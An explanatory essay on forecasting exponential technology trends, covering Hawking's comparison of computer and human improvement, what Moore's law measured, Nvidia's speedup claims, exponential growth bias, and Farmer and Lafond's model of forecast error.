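# Extrapolating exponential technology trends and comparing rates of improvement in biology and computing

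## The claim that computers improve faster than brains

Forecasters often predict a technology's future by extrapolation, which means continuing a trend beyond the data. Extrapolation is attractive in computing because several measures of computer hardware have doubled at fairly regular intervals for decades. Some writers compare this pace with how slowly living things change and conclude that machines must overtake people. The physicist Stephen Hawking gave the best-known version of this argument in a September 2001 interview with the German magazine *Focus*.

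British newspapers reported Hawking's interview the day before the magazine appeared. *Hawking* (Carrell, 2001), in the Independent, quoted him as saying, "In contrast with our intellect, computers double their performance every 18 months". He saw a real danger that computers would develop intelligence and take over the world. He proposed using genetic engineering to raise human intelligence, or wiring computers to the brain so that they remained tools. *Alter our DNA or robots will take over, warns Hawking* (Paton Walsh, 2001), in the Observer, mistakenly gave the doubling time as "every month". At that rate, performance would increase 262,144-fold in 18 months, rather than doubling.

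Hawking's own words were a little different. KurzweilAI.net, a website founded by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, asked him for the English original, which Angelica (2001) published in *Hawking misquoted on computers taking over*. In it, Hawking says genetic engineering will be slow because one must wait about 18 years to see the effect of a change to the genetic code, whereas computers double their "speed and memories" every 18 months. He repeated the answer almost word for word in October, in English, to the Daily Telegraph's science editor (Highfield (2001), in *Roger Highfield talks to Stephen Hawking about life, the universe and everything*). The 18 years are the time a child takes to grow up, and Hawking gives no growth rate for human intellect. The contrast with "our intellect" apparently arose when the interview was translated from English into German and back, and that version spread.

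Hawking had already made the case at greater length in a White House lecture of March 1998, *Science in the Next Millennium*. He estimated that the information in DNA grew by about one bit (one yes-or-no answer) every hundred years for the first two billion years of life, and by about one bit a year over the last few million years. He said human DNA had not changed significantly in ten thousand years, while computers doubled their speed and complexity every 18 months. He granted that this doubling could not go on indefinitely, but thought it would probably last until computers were about as complex as the human brain. He argued that if complicated molecules can make a person intelligent, equally complicated circuits can make a machine intelligent, and that the machine could then design something even more complex.

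Hawking's later statements differ in emphasis. In December 2014, in the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, he said that humans, "limited by slow biological evolution, couldn't compete, and would be superseded". In that interview he attributed the machines' advantage to an AI redesigning itself at an ever increasing rate, and did not mention regular doubling of hardware. The same month, in the Financial Times' *Hawking warns on rise of the machines*, he used both the comparison of 18 years with 18 months and the line about slow evolution. He was more guarded in the chapter *Will Artificial Intelligence Outsmart Us?* in his last book, *Brief Answers to the Big Questions* (2018), where he wrote that if computers keep doubling every 18 months, they are likely to overtake human intelligence at some point in the next hundred years.

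Kurzweil answered the *Focus* interview within days. In *Response to Stephen Hawking* (2001), he agreed that computers were improving faster than brains but disagreed about what to do. He called Hawking's view of how fast machine intelligence was accelerating "essentially on target", and added a second source of growth, researchers' progress in working out how the brain functions. He thought engineering smarter children would be "absurdly slow", since machines would pass the human level before the first such generation grew up. Gene therapy for adults would work no better, he argued, because a brain built from DNA would still run on electrochemical signals, which he put at 100 million times slower than electronic circuits. He favoured linking brains to computers, but expected even that to keep people level with machines for only a couple of extra decades. He also disagreed that machine intelligence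 was a fate to avoid.

### The inference in steps

Written out, with the steps that usually go unspoken, the reasoning runs like this:

1. The capability of computer hardware doubles at a fixed interval, about 18 months.
2. It will keep doubling at that interval for long enough to matter.
3. Human biology barely changes over the same period.
4. Hardware and human intelligence lie on a common scale, so that one can pass the other.
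5. Therefore machines will overtake people, and soon.

The argument has two parts. The first is an extrapolation about hardware alone, that it will keep doubling because it has doubled in the past. The second is a comparison between hardware and people, which requires both that people improve slowly and that the two can be measured on the same scale.

The claim combines an extrapolation with a comparison, and either can be wrong while the other is right. If chips stopped improving next year, well short of whatever a brain does, computers would not overtake people even if the comparison were sound. Chips could also keep doubling on schedule for another century, as extrapolated, but if what doubles is not what makes people intelligent, it would not follow that computers overtake them. People might also improve. Hawking suggested genetic engineering, which would speed up the biology, and a brain-computer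 link, which would let people share in the growth of the hardware.

In 1998, Hawking offered complexity as a common scale. He measured the complexity of DNA in bits and ranked the computers of the day below an earthworm's brain. The *Focus* answer omits this scale and gives only a doubling time for computers and a waiting time for people.

How soon computers overtake brains also depends on the size of the gap at the start. A thousandfold gap takes ten doublings to close, or 15 years at 18 months per doubling, and a millionfold gap takes 30 years. Hawking and Kurzweil both accepted rapid exponential growth in computing, but Hawking, in his 1998 lecture, expected little of the change within a hundred years, while Kurzweil expected machines to surpass the human level within about a generation. To estimate the crossing date, when a growing quantity reaches its benchmark, a forecaster needs the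 doubling time, the benchmark, and the machines' current distance from it.

### Adding and doubling

Linear growth adds the same amount in each period. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor in each period, and the time it takes to multiply by two is its doubling time. A quantity that starts at N₀ and has doubling time T stands, after a time t, at

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/T).

Take two quantities that both start at 100. One gains 10 every year; the other doubles every two years.

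| Year | Adds 10 a year | Doubles every two years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 120 | 200 |
| 4 | 140 | 400 |
| 6 | 160 | 800 |
| 8 | 180 | 1,600 |
| 10 | 200 | 3,200 |
| 20 | 300 | 102,400 |

The linear quantity also doubles in its first ten years, but its next doubling, from 200 to 400, takes twenty years, and the one after that takes forty, because the fixed gain of 10 a year is a shrinking share of the total. The exponential quantity grows by a constant percentage, here about 41% a year, so its absolute gains grow too, from 100 in the first two years to 1,600 in the two years before year 10.

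An ordinary graph shows this badly. If the vertical axis reaches 102,400, the value at year 10 sits about 3% of the way up, and the whole first decade looks flat. The usual solution is a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances represent equal multiples, so the step from 100 to 200 is as tall as the step from 1,600 to 3,200. The doubling quantity becomes a straight line whose slope gives the doubling time, while the linear quantity becomes a curve that rises ever more gently. A reader can therefore test whether growth is exponential by plotting it on this scale and looking for a straight line, and can forecast by extending that line.

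Exponential growth can be slow, and it may be impossible to sustain. Hawking himself used the world's population as an example in 1998, when it was growing by about 1.9% a year. He gave the doubling time as 40 years (37 is closer) and noted that if the growth continued, people would be standing shoulder to shoulder by 2600.

### What Moore counted

The doubling in all these statements goes back to Gordon Moore, who was director of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor and later co-founded Intel. An integrated circuit, or chip, is a single piece of silicon carrying many electronic components, such as resistors and transistors, which act as switches. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) asked how many components it made economic sense to put on one chip. Adding components spreads the cost of the silicon and its package over more of them, but eventually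 so many chips come out faulty that the cost per component rises again. In 1965, the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per chip. Moore observed that this number had roughly doubled every year, saw no reason for the rate to change much for at least ten years, and projected 65,000 components per chip by 1975.

Moore had very little data. In *The End of Moore's Law*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks finds just four actual chips on the original graph, with 8, 16, 32 and 64 components, for the years 1962 to 1965. A fifth point, for 1959, is a single component. The vertical axis is logarithmic, with each notch a doubling, and Moore continued the line for ten more notches. Years later he told Scientific American that he had had no real feeling for how precise the forecast was (Gibbs, 1997, *Gordon E. Moore*). His argument that chips would make electronics cheap hardly depended on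 precision.

The forecast was still quite accurate, though how accurate depends on which chips one counts. By 1975 Intel was preparing a memory chip with some 32,000 components, according to the chip-manufacturing specialist Chris Mack in IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* (2015). That is half the predicted number, or one doubling short after ten years. The researcher Ilkka Tuomi is more critical in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002), pointing out that Intel soon withdrew the chip, and that the 1965 forecast concerned the chip that was cheapest to make per component, whereas by 1975 Moore was plotting the most complex one.

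In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) broke down the roughly 65,000-fold growth in components since 1959 that yearly doubling implied. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20 and finer lines for about 32, which together make 640. He attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to "cleverness" in circuit and device design, chiefly ways of wasting less of the chip's surface. Chips could keep getting larger and lines finer, but cleverness was nearly exhausted, with perhaps another factor of four left. Moore therefore expected growth to slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade. Intel's *Press Kit* now states the law in this form, with the number of transistors on a chip doubling every two years at little extra cost. The engineer Carver Mead coined the name "Moore's law", according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*.

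Hawking's figure of 18 months appears in neither paper. Moore told Gibbs, "I never said 18 months." The figure came from David House, a colleague at Intel. *Keeping Up with Moore's Law* recounts that House expected the *performance* of a chip to double every 18 months, because chips were gaining more transistors and each transistor was also getting faster. People then applied his figure to Moore's count of components, which grew more slowly. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,250 transistors in 1971. Doubling every 18 months would have brought the count to about 1.5 billion by 2000, but the Pentium 4 of that year had 42 million, which fits a doubling time of two years.

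Transistor count, speed and cost have not always improved at the same rate. Smaller transistors also switched faster, so count and speed rose together until the mid-2000s, when heat became the limit, as the physicist Richard Jones explains in Soft Machines' *Moore's Law, past and future*. Chips kept gaining transistors, but raw computing power grew much more slowly than before. Memory, the other half of Hawking's "speed and memories", has improved at a different rate from processors. According to Mack's article in IEEE Spectrum, memory chips doubled about every 18 months while processors took two years. More recently, the main type of computer memory has doubled only about once a decade, according to *the pace of progress 4 years later*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Moore forecast cost separately even in 1965, when he expected the cheapest chip to hold twenty times as many components by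 1970 and each component to cost a tenth as much. Hutcheson (2025), in *Moore's Law is dead. Long live Moore's Law*, reports that the cost of a given area of silicon is now rising faster than the number of transistors that fit on it.

Popular accounts conflate these quantities. In *Turing's Prophecy*, Kurzweil states Moore's law as a doubling of speed and memory for the same money every 18 months, and says that it has held since the punched-card machines of the 1890 US census, some seventy years before the first integrated circuit. He is tracking price-performance, the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys. Price-performance may well have grown exponentially, but evidence about the number of transistors on a chip cannot show whether it did. The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore* opens with Moore's remark that his law had come to mean almost anything in the semiconductor industry that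 forms a straight line on logarithmic paper.

Transistor counts, speed and memory are even less direct measures of usefulness, because they describe what goes into a computation rather than its output, such as the tasks a machine can do. Hawking told his White House audience that the computers of 1998 had the advantage of speed but "show no sign of intelligence". He expected computers to become intelligent once their circuits were complex enough.

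## The arithmetic of doubling and of million-fold gains

The size of an exponential forecast depends on how many doublings fit into the time it covers. A time t holds t/T doublings, where T is the doubling time, and they multiply the quantity by 2^(t/T). Rearranging this formula gives the time that a growth factor G takes:

t = T × log₂ G,

where log₂ G is the number of doublings that make up G. Twenty doublings come to 1,048,576, roughly a million.

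| Doubling time | Growth per year | Growth in ten years | Time to a million-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 1.4 times | 32 times | 40 years |
| 18 months | 1.6 times | about 100 times | 30 years |
| 12 months | 2 times | 1,024 times | 20 years |
| 7 months | 3.3 times | about 145,000 times | 12 years |
| 4 months | 8 times | about 1.1 billion times | 7 years |

The first two rows match the two common versions of Moore's law, Moore's own two years and the 18 months that David House expected for performance. Over 30 years, an 18-month doubling time gives 20 doublings, or a gain of about 1,000,000, while a 24-month doubling time gives 15, or about 33,000. Choosing the wrong version therefore produces an error of a factor of 32. This error grows exponentially, from a factor of about 3 after ten years to about 1,000 after sixty. Predicted dates are less sensitive to the doubling time,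 because T multiplies log₂ G instead of appearing in an exponent. If the doubling time is a third longer, the wait for a million-fold gain is also a third longer, 40 years instead of 30.

### Huang's million

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told investors in February 2023 that the company had made large language models, the type of AI behind ChatGPT, run a million times faster over the past decade. He hoped for another million-fold gain over the next, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia predicts AI models one million times more powerful than ChatGPT*. A million-fold gain in ten years requires speed to double about every six months, since 20 doublings multiply it by 2^20 = 1,048,576.

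For comparison, Huang said that Moore's law "in its best days, would have delivered 100x in a decade". That requires doubling every 18 months, while doubling every two years gives 32x. In his March 2026 keynote (Nvidia's *Transcript*, 2026), he described Moore's law as performance doubling "every couple of years", which implies the lower figure.

Huang has also stated a more modest hope, to "double or triple performance every year at scale" for ten years (quoted in Nenni, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Predicts 'Hyper Moore's Law' Pace for AI*). Doubling every year would multiply performance by 1,024 over the decade, and tripling would multiply it by 59,049, about one-seventeenth of a million-fold gain.

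It is hard to pin down what grew a million-fold. In March 2022 Huang credited the gain to specialised computing "at data center scale and combined with machine learning", which covers much more than a chip, as quoted in BigDATAwire's *Nvidia CEO Touts a 'Million X' Speedup in AI* (2022). On the 2023 call he listed processors, whole systems, the links between chips, software frameworks, algorithms and the AI models themselves, according to Insider Monkey's *NVIDIA Corporation (NASDAQ:NVDA) Q4 2023 Earnings Call Transcript*. He added that work that once took a couple of months now takes about ten days. That is about a sixfold gain, so if the million-fold figure is right, nearly all of the improvement must have gone into bigger jobs rather than shorter waits.

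In February 2024, Huang used the figure to argue that the world would not need to spend trillions of dollars on AI chips, because computers would become a million times faster again. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says $7 trillion isn't needed for AI* also compared the speeds of two Nvidia chips at the same kind of arithmetic. One performed 125 trillion operations a second in 2018, and the H200, the current model in 2024, performed 1,979 trillion. That 16-fold gain in about six years is a doubling every 18 months, the pace Huang had attributed to Moore's law at its best. When he repeated the million-fold claim in 2025, he did not say whether he meant hardware or software, according to Tom's Hardware's *In the last 10 years, AI has advanced 1 million times*.

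### The thousand-fold gain per chip

Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, has broken down a smaller and better-defined gain, in the speed of single chips at inference (running an AI model after its training). According to his Hot Chips slides, *NVIDIA Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), the K20X of 2012 ran at 3.94 trillion operations a second and the recent H100 at 4,000 trillion, about a thousand times as many. Merritt's post on Nvidia's blog, *Heeding Huang’s Law*, lists the factors behind this gain. Dally updated his account in a lecture at the National University of Singapore, *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026), which put the gain at 5,000-fold over 12 years.

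| Source of the gain | Ten years, 1,000-fold | Twelve years, 5,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16 | 32 |
| More complex instructions | 12.5 | about 13 |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5 | 3 |
| Skipping zeros (sparsity) | 2 | 2 |
| Two pieces of silicon counted as one GPU | none | 2 |

The factors multiply, so the first column comes to 16 × 12.5 × 2.5 × 2 = 1,000. The 13 in the second column is 5,000 divided by the other four factors.

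The largest factor comes from writing numbers with fewer binary digits, or bits. Nvidia had designed its 2012 chips for graphics and scientific computing, so they did AI arithmetic with 32-bit numbers. Neural networks can work with much less precise numbers, and Nvidia moved in stages to 16, 8 and 4 bits. Multiplication uses most of the energy and, as in long multiplication on paper, every digit of one number has to be multiplied by every digit of the other. Halving the number of bits therefore cuts the energy to about a quarter. By this rule, three halvings would reduce the energy by a factor of 64, though Dally counts a factor of 32.

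A GPU uses a smaller share of its energy for overhead when each instruction performs more arithmetic. By Dally's figures, fetching and decoding an instruction and its data uses about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while the multiplication and addition it performs use about 1.5. The early chips therefore used twenty times as much energy for overhead as for arithmetic. Nvidia introduced instructions that perform more arithmetic at once, including one in 2017 that performs 128 operations. Overhead in its current GPUs is about 11%.

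Sparsity gives a factor of two because the hardware can skip multiplications by zero when half the numbers in a model are zeros. The manufacturing process, which makes transistors smaller, is the part of the gain closest to Moore's law, and it contributed a factor of only 3 to the total of 5,000. The process names, from "28 nanometre" to "4 nanometre", suggest a sevenfold shrinkage, but Dally says the spacing of the wiring shrank by slightly less than a factor of three. The 5,000-fold gain is a little over twelve doublings, and the manufacturing process supplied about one and a half of them.

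These shares depend partly on how each contribution is calculated. The Next Platform divides the same thousand-fold gain into factors of 2.5 for the manufacturing process, 4 for number formats and 100 for chip design. Its factor of 4 is the ratio of 32 bits to 8, while Nvidia's 16 is the square of that ratio. In both accounts, the manufacturing process contributed little.

For a forecast, it matters more which gains can be repeated. Numbers that are already down to 4 bits can be halved only twice more, to a single bit, which can take only two values. Even if AI models still worked with such numbers, and each halving saved the full factor of four, the total further gain would be a factor of 16. Eliminating the last 11% of instruction overhead would add only about 12% to performance. Putting more silicon into each GPU can continue for longer, but each doubling of performance then uses twice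 the silicon. Nvidia was already doing this by Dally's second account, where the step from 1,000 to 5,000 comes almost entirely from shortening the numbers once more and from adding the second piece of silicon, which Dally described as "we kind of cheated a little bit".

Dally nonetheless expects rapid gains to continue and, Merritt reports, sees room for still simpler number formats, more sparsity, and better memory and communication circuits. Engineers have found new methods for more than a decade and may well find more. But the old methods cannot simply be repeated, so a forecast of another thousand-fold gain depends on methods still to be developed. Moore faced a similar problem in 1975, when he judged that "cleverness" in circuit design was nearly exhausted and lowered his forecast.

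### From one chip to a million

If a single chip becomes a thousand times faster, a million-fold gain requires another factor of a thousand from better software or from more chips, which cost more money. In his Singapore lecture, Dally said that the computation needed to train a leading AI model rose about 10 million-fold between 2012 and 2024, while one GPU became 5,000 times faster. The remaining factor of 2,000 came from running many GPUs in parallel. Researchers trained AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that set off the current wave of AI, on two GPUs, while large training runs now use thousands. The 10 million-fold increase is about 23 doublings, of which about 12 came from better chips and 11 from using more of them. Growth from adding chips can continue only while budgets keep growing.

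Software can also contribute a great deal. In the 2026 keynote, Huang said new software had raised the average output of the same machines from about 700 tokens (fragments of words) a second to nearly 5,000, a sevenfold gain. A chip's specifications do not include these gains, and a gain on one AI model may not carry over to another.

The starting point matters as much as the rate. In the same keynote, Nvidia announced "40 million times more compute in just ten years", starting from the DGX-1 of 2016, a single computer with eight GPUs that performed 170 trillion operations a second. Forty million times that is 6.8 billion trillion. Nvidia says its new Vera Rubin POD, a system of 40 racks and 1,152 GPUs, performs 60 million trillion operations a second, which is about 350,000 times as many as the DGX-1. At the top speed Nvidia lists for one Rubin GPU, 50,000 trillion operations a second, a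 40 million-fold gain would take about 136,000 GPUs. By Nvidia's planning figures, a site running them would draw about 340 megawatts. The claim therefore holds only if it compares one computer with a very large data centre. The gain would then be a 17,000-fold increase in the number of GPUs multiplied by an increase of about 2,400-fold in the speed of each.

Much of that 2,400-fold gain comes from shorter number formats, because the 2016 speed is for 16-bit numbers and the Rubin speed is for 4-bit ones. At 16 bits, a Rubin GPU performs 4,000 trillion operations a second, about 190 times as many as the 2016 chip. At 32 bits, it performs 130 trillion, only 33 times as many as the K20X of 2012, whereas doubling every two years would have given a 128-fold gain by now. The 32-bit comparison understates progress for AI, which no longer needs such long numbers, but the 4-bit comparison includes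 the gain from shortening the numbers, which chip designers can do only a few times.

Even published ratios between two named chips need checking. Tom's Hardware reported in 2025 that Nvidia said its B200 chip had 20,000 times the inference performance of its 2016 P100. Dally's figures are 21.2 trillion operations a second for the P100's generation and about 20,000 trillion for the B200's, a ratio of about 940. The 20,000 may be the newer chip's speed in trillions of operations a second, mistaken for a ratio.

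Speed per chip also differs from speed per dollar or per unit of energy. Comparing two of its systems, Nvidia cites tests showing 50 times the performance per watt but a 35-fold cut in the cost per token. Some million-fold claims describe demand for computing rather than the performance of machines. Huang said in March 2026 that demand had risen a million-fold in two years, which would be a doubling about every five weeks. He multiplied a 10,000-fold rise in the computation each task needs by a roughly 100-fold rise in use to get this figure, and called it "the feeling that we all have".

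### Guessing and calculating

People who estimate exponential growth without a formula usually guess too low, a tendency called exponential growth bias. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a pollution index that rose from 3 to 148 over five years, multiplying by about 2.7 each year, and asked what it would be five years later. Continuing the series gives about 22,000, but nine in ten participants guessed less than half of that.

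*Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* models the 1975 results by assuming that people extrapolated as if they used the right kind of formula but with too small a growth exponent, typically less than a fifth of its true size. A million-fold gain takes about twenty doublings. Someone who used a fifth of the true exponent would predict only four doublings, or a 16-fold gain. As the title indicates, showing people a longer stretch of the series did not improve their extrapolations.

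A low answer in such an experiment is not necessarily a mistake. Five numbers are not enough to show that growth will continue, and a sensible person might doubt that pollution could keep multiplying by 2.7 every year. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, avoided this problem by stating the growth rate. In March 2020, during the first wave of Covid-19, they surveyed 227 people, nearly all of them students at Swiss universities and none in science or engineering. Participants were asked to imagine a country with 974 infections and estimate, without a calculator, the number after 30 days. One group read that infections grew by 26% a day, and the other that they doubled every three days. In both cases the correct answer is about a million.

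The median guess was 15,000 in the first group, where 90% of participants guessed too low, and 256,000 in the second, where 67% did. Adding 26% of the original 974 every day would give about 8,600, so the first group's median was far closer to linear growth than to the correct answer. The second group's median amounts to eight of the ten doublings. When growth was slower, at 9% a day (a doubling every eight days), the correct answer was about 13,000 and the medians were 5,000 and 15,000. People who think in doubling times can come close, and may even guess slightly high, when the number of doublings is small.

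The bias persisted even though more than four in five participants in each group believed that most of the others had guessed too low. Schonger and Sele recommend converting growth rates into doubling times with the rule of 72, an approximation that divides 72 by the percentage growth per period. For growth of 26% a day, the rule gives a doubling time of 2.8 days, while the true value is 3.

The bias also appears outside the laboratory. The economists Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman (2009) studied it in American households, using a version of Wagenaar and Sagaria's model. They linked it to underestimates of loan interest rates and the future value of savings, and found that more biased households borrowed more and saved less. For example, a $1,000 loan repaid in twelve monthly instalments of $100 seems to cost 20% a year, but the true annual rate is about 35%, because the borrower owes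 the full $1,000 only for the first month.

*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) found a similar pattern in people's memory of recent events. Asked to recall coronavirus case numbers for five days in March 2020, participants gave figures that rose almost in a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two. On average they underestimated the growth by 46%. Inverting the quantity, so that it falls instead of rising, seems to help. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (Timmers and Wagenaar) found that people made much smaller errors when extrapolating a falling series than a rising one, though only about a quarter of those who saw numbers got the answer right.

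Using the formula removes this bias, but the forecast is still sensitive to errors in the doubling time. Suppose a forecaster expects a million-fold gain in 30 years from an 18-month doubling time. If the true doubling time is 10% longer, the gain will be only about 300,000-fold, and if it is 10% shorter, about 4.9 million-fold. If it is 24 months, the forecast will be 32 times too high. For comparison, the median guess of the Swiss students who read the daily growth rate was about 67 times too low. The predicted date is less sensitive, since a 10% error in the doubling time means the million-fold gain arrives after 27 or 33 years instead of 30.

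## How far ahead a steady trend can be forecast

No technology improves at a perfectly constant rate, so a forecaster who extends a trend needs to know how far the outcome is likely to stray from it. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, estimated this from the cost records of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, polystyrene and beer. Most of their data are inflation-adjusted unit costs. Whenever the unit cost halves, the amount a fixed sum buys doubles, so the results also apply to price-performance.

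### Shocks that fade and shocks that last

The traditional method is to plot the logarithm of cost against time and fit the straight line that passes closest to the points. The logarithm of cost in year t is then

y(t) = y(0) + μt + e(t),

where μ is the yearly change (negative when costs fall) and e(t) is that year's departure from the line. These departures have no lasting effect. If a shortage makes solar panels dearer this year, next year's price should be back near the line.

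Farmer and Lafond instead treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t).

Each year's value is the previous year's, shifted by the constant drift μ and a random shock n(t). A shock that makes panels 15% more expensive this year leaves every later price 15% higher than it would otherwise have been, unless later shocks offset it. Because shocks accumulate, the cost can move far from its original trend line and not return.

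A straight-line fit and a random walk can give quite different forecasts from the same data. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) fitted a straight line to the cost of solar electricity from 1977 to 2009. Costs had risen in the last few years, partly because materials had become more expensive, so the line's forecast for the next year was well below the last observed cost. A random-walk forecast would have started from that last cost.

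Most technology records are too short for the standard statistical tests to show which model is right. Farmer and Lafond prefer the random walk because its forecasts were more accurate on average, especially over short periods.

### The size of the error

Suppose the record contains m yearly changes. The forecaster estimates the drift by their average, μ̂, and predicts that the logarithm of cost will change by μ̂τ over the next τ years. It will actually change by μτ plus τ new shocks, so the error is

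τ(μ − μ̂) + n(t+1) + … + n(t+τ).

Let K be the standard deviation of the yearly shocks, so that each has variance K². The variances of independent quantities add, and the τ future shocks together contribute τK². The average of m past changes has variance K²/m. The forecast multiplies any mistake in that average by τ, which multiplies its variance by τ² and gives τ²K²/m. Past and future shocks are independent, so the total is

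variance of the error = K²(τ + τ²/m).

Farmer and Lafond derive the same expression, then account for the forecaster also having to estimate K. Estimating K doubles the expected squared error (measured against the estimated K) when the record has five changes, but adds only 12% when it has twenty.

The first term, τ, comes from future shocks and would remain even if the forecaster knew the drift exactly. The second, τ²/m, comes from error in the estimated drift. The two are equal when τ = m, where the forecast extends as far ahead as the record extends back. For longer forecasts, the second term is larger.

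For a technology that doubles its performance every two years, with K = 0.15 (shocks of roughly 15% a year) and a 20-year record, the central forecast ten years ahead is a 32-fold gain. The error variance is 0.15² × (10 + 100/20) = 0.34, so the standard deviation is 0.58 on the natural-log scale. About 95% of outcomes should lie within 1.96 standard deviations, or 1.14, which is a factor of about 3.1 (e^1.14) above or below the central forecast. The range therefore runs from roughly 10-fold to 100-fold.

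Thirty years ahead, the central forecast is about a 33,000-fold improvement, and the variance is 0.15² × (30 + 900/20) = 1.69. The 95% range is a factor of 13 either way, from about 2,600 to 420,000. A factor of 13 is 3.7 doublings, so the technology might plausibly reach a 33,000-fold improvement about seven years early or late.

With yearly departures of the same size, the straight-line model gives a much narrower 95% range, a factor of 1.4 either way after ten years and 1.7 after thirty. Much of the apparent precision of a long extrapolation can therefore come from assuming that shocks fade.

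### Hindcasts on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula with hindcasts, which are forecasts of past years made using only earlier data. They started with 66 technologies, mostly from a Santa Fe Institute database, and dropped 13 whose records showed no statistically significant improvement. For the other 53, they took each run of six consecutive years (five yearly changes), estimated the drift and the size of the shocks, and forecast every later year in the record up to 20 years ahead. This produced 6,391 forecasts. They divided each error by the estimated K to make errors comparable between stable and volatile technologies.

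The errors grew with the forecasting period much as the formula predicts, but the average squared error was about twice the predicted size, probably because shocks in successive years are correlated. A year of unusually fast cost cuts tends to be followed by another, partly because published figures often average prices over a whole year. Farmer and Lafond therefore let each year's shock include a fraction θ of the previous year's new disturbance. With θ = 0.63, the predicted errors matched the observed ones at all 20 forecasting distances, within the range expected by chance.

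Farmer and Lafond chose θ = 0.63 to produce this match, so the overall size of the errors is not an independent test. The growth of the errors with forecast distance is a better test, because a single value of θ had to fit all 20 distances. Averaging the estimates for individual technologies gave only 0.25, which predicted errors that were too small. Farmer and Lafond think θ probably differs between technologies, but the records are too short to measure it for each one.

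With θ = 0.63, the ten-year range in the example widens from 10–100 to about 7–150. The thirty-year range becomes roughly 1,000 to 1,000,000.

Farmer and Lafond's forecast errors shrank as they used longer records, up to 16 yearly changes, so old data were still informative. They could not go beyond 16 and keep a reasonable number of technologies. Over longer periods, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast. This bias could easily be chance up to 11 years ahead, but there is some evidence that it is real further out, though from fewer technologies.

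The rates of improvement themselves vary enormously:

| Technology | Average yearly fall in cost | Time for cost to halve | Yearly shocks (K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 57% | 10 months | 0.83 |
| Hard disks | 44% | 14 months | 0.32 |
| Transistors | 39% | 17 months | 0.24 |
| Computer memory (DRAM) | 36% | 18 months | 0.38 |
| Solar modules | 10% | 7 years | 0.15 |
| Polystyrene | 6% | 12 years | 0.09 |
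| Primary aluminium | 2% | over 30 years | 0.08 |

Technologies that improve faster also have larger shocks. Farmer and Lafond found that K is roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement, though they knew of no reason to expect this. For a technology that doubles every two years, this relation gives a K of about 0.28, so the technology in the example, with a K of 0.15, is unusually steady. Raising K to 0.28 would widen the ten-year range from a factor of 3 either way to a factor of 8, even if the shocks were independent.

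Moore's 1965 forecast of 65,000 components per chip was only one doubling too high after ten years, which looks lucky by this standard. If the number of components per chip fluctuated as much as transistor prices did (K = 0.24), the formula gives a forecast based on his six years of data a 95% range of about 6,000 to 700,000, a factor of 11 either way.

Some technologies have no downward trend to extend. The inflation-adjusted price of coal has fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years and is now about where it was in 1890. Nuclear electricity in the United States generally became two or three times more expensive over the period Farmer and Lafond examined. Solar modules, which reached the market at about the same time as nuclear power, fell from about $1,910 a watt in 1956 to $0.82 in 2013, both in 2013 dollars. A planner in the 1950s could not have used the method to predict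 whether nuclear or solar power would become cheap, because it requires a record of past prices.

### The solar forecast

Farmer and Lafond used 33 yearly changes in solar module prices, with a drift of −10% a year and K = 0.15, to forecast prices from 2013 to 2030. Their central forecast was that prices would keep falling by about 10% a year, to about 15 cents a watt in 2030. They put the chance that modules would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013 at roughly 5%. With θ = 0.63, the formula gives a standard deviation of about 1.03 after 17 years. The expected fall of 1.7 is 1.65 standard deviations, and a normal distribution leaves about 5% beyond that distance.

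Solar module prices have fallen faster than the central forecast. By late 2024 Chinese manufacturers were exporting modules at about 10 cents a watt, or roughly 8 cents in 2013 dollars. The model's central forecast for 2024 is 27 cents, with a 95% range from about 6 cents to $1.25. The actual price was near the bottom of that range and had already fallen below the central forecast for 2030.

According to *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, solar costs fell by about 15% a year between 2010 and 2020, compared with the average of 2.6% assumed in energy models. An extrapolation at 10% a year also underestimated the decline, but by much less.

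Farmer and Lafond also calculated the chance that solar modules would become cheaper than a competitor, which is the same kind of problem as forecasting when computers will overtake a fixed benchmark. They imagined a competitor that cost a third as much as solar in 2013 and, like coal, had no cost trend. The central estimate for the crossing is 2024, but the uncertainty is large, with a long tail of later dates. If the competitor's cost never changed, their formula would give solar about a 10% chance of being cheaper after five years, 50% after eleven, and only 89% after thirty. The tail is long because solar's true rate of cost decline may be slower than the record suggests, which could delay the crossing by decades.

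### Rival formulas and expert judgement

Forecasters can predict cost from production as well as from time. Nagy and colleagues compared six formulas on 62 technologies, each with 10 to 39 years of data. One was the generalised form of Moore's law, in which cost falls exponentially with time. Another was Wright's law, in which unit cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production (everything made so far) doubles. A third used annual production, to capture the savings from larger scale. The other three were Wright's law with a one-year delay, a formula combining cumulative and annual production, and a formula combining cumulative production and time.

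Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. The economist William Nordhaus's formula, which combined time with cumulative production, fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues left it out of the final comparison. This is typical of overfitting, in which a formula with too many adjustable parameters follows accidents in the old data. Accuracy varied about ten times as much between technologies as it did among the remaining formulas.

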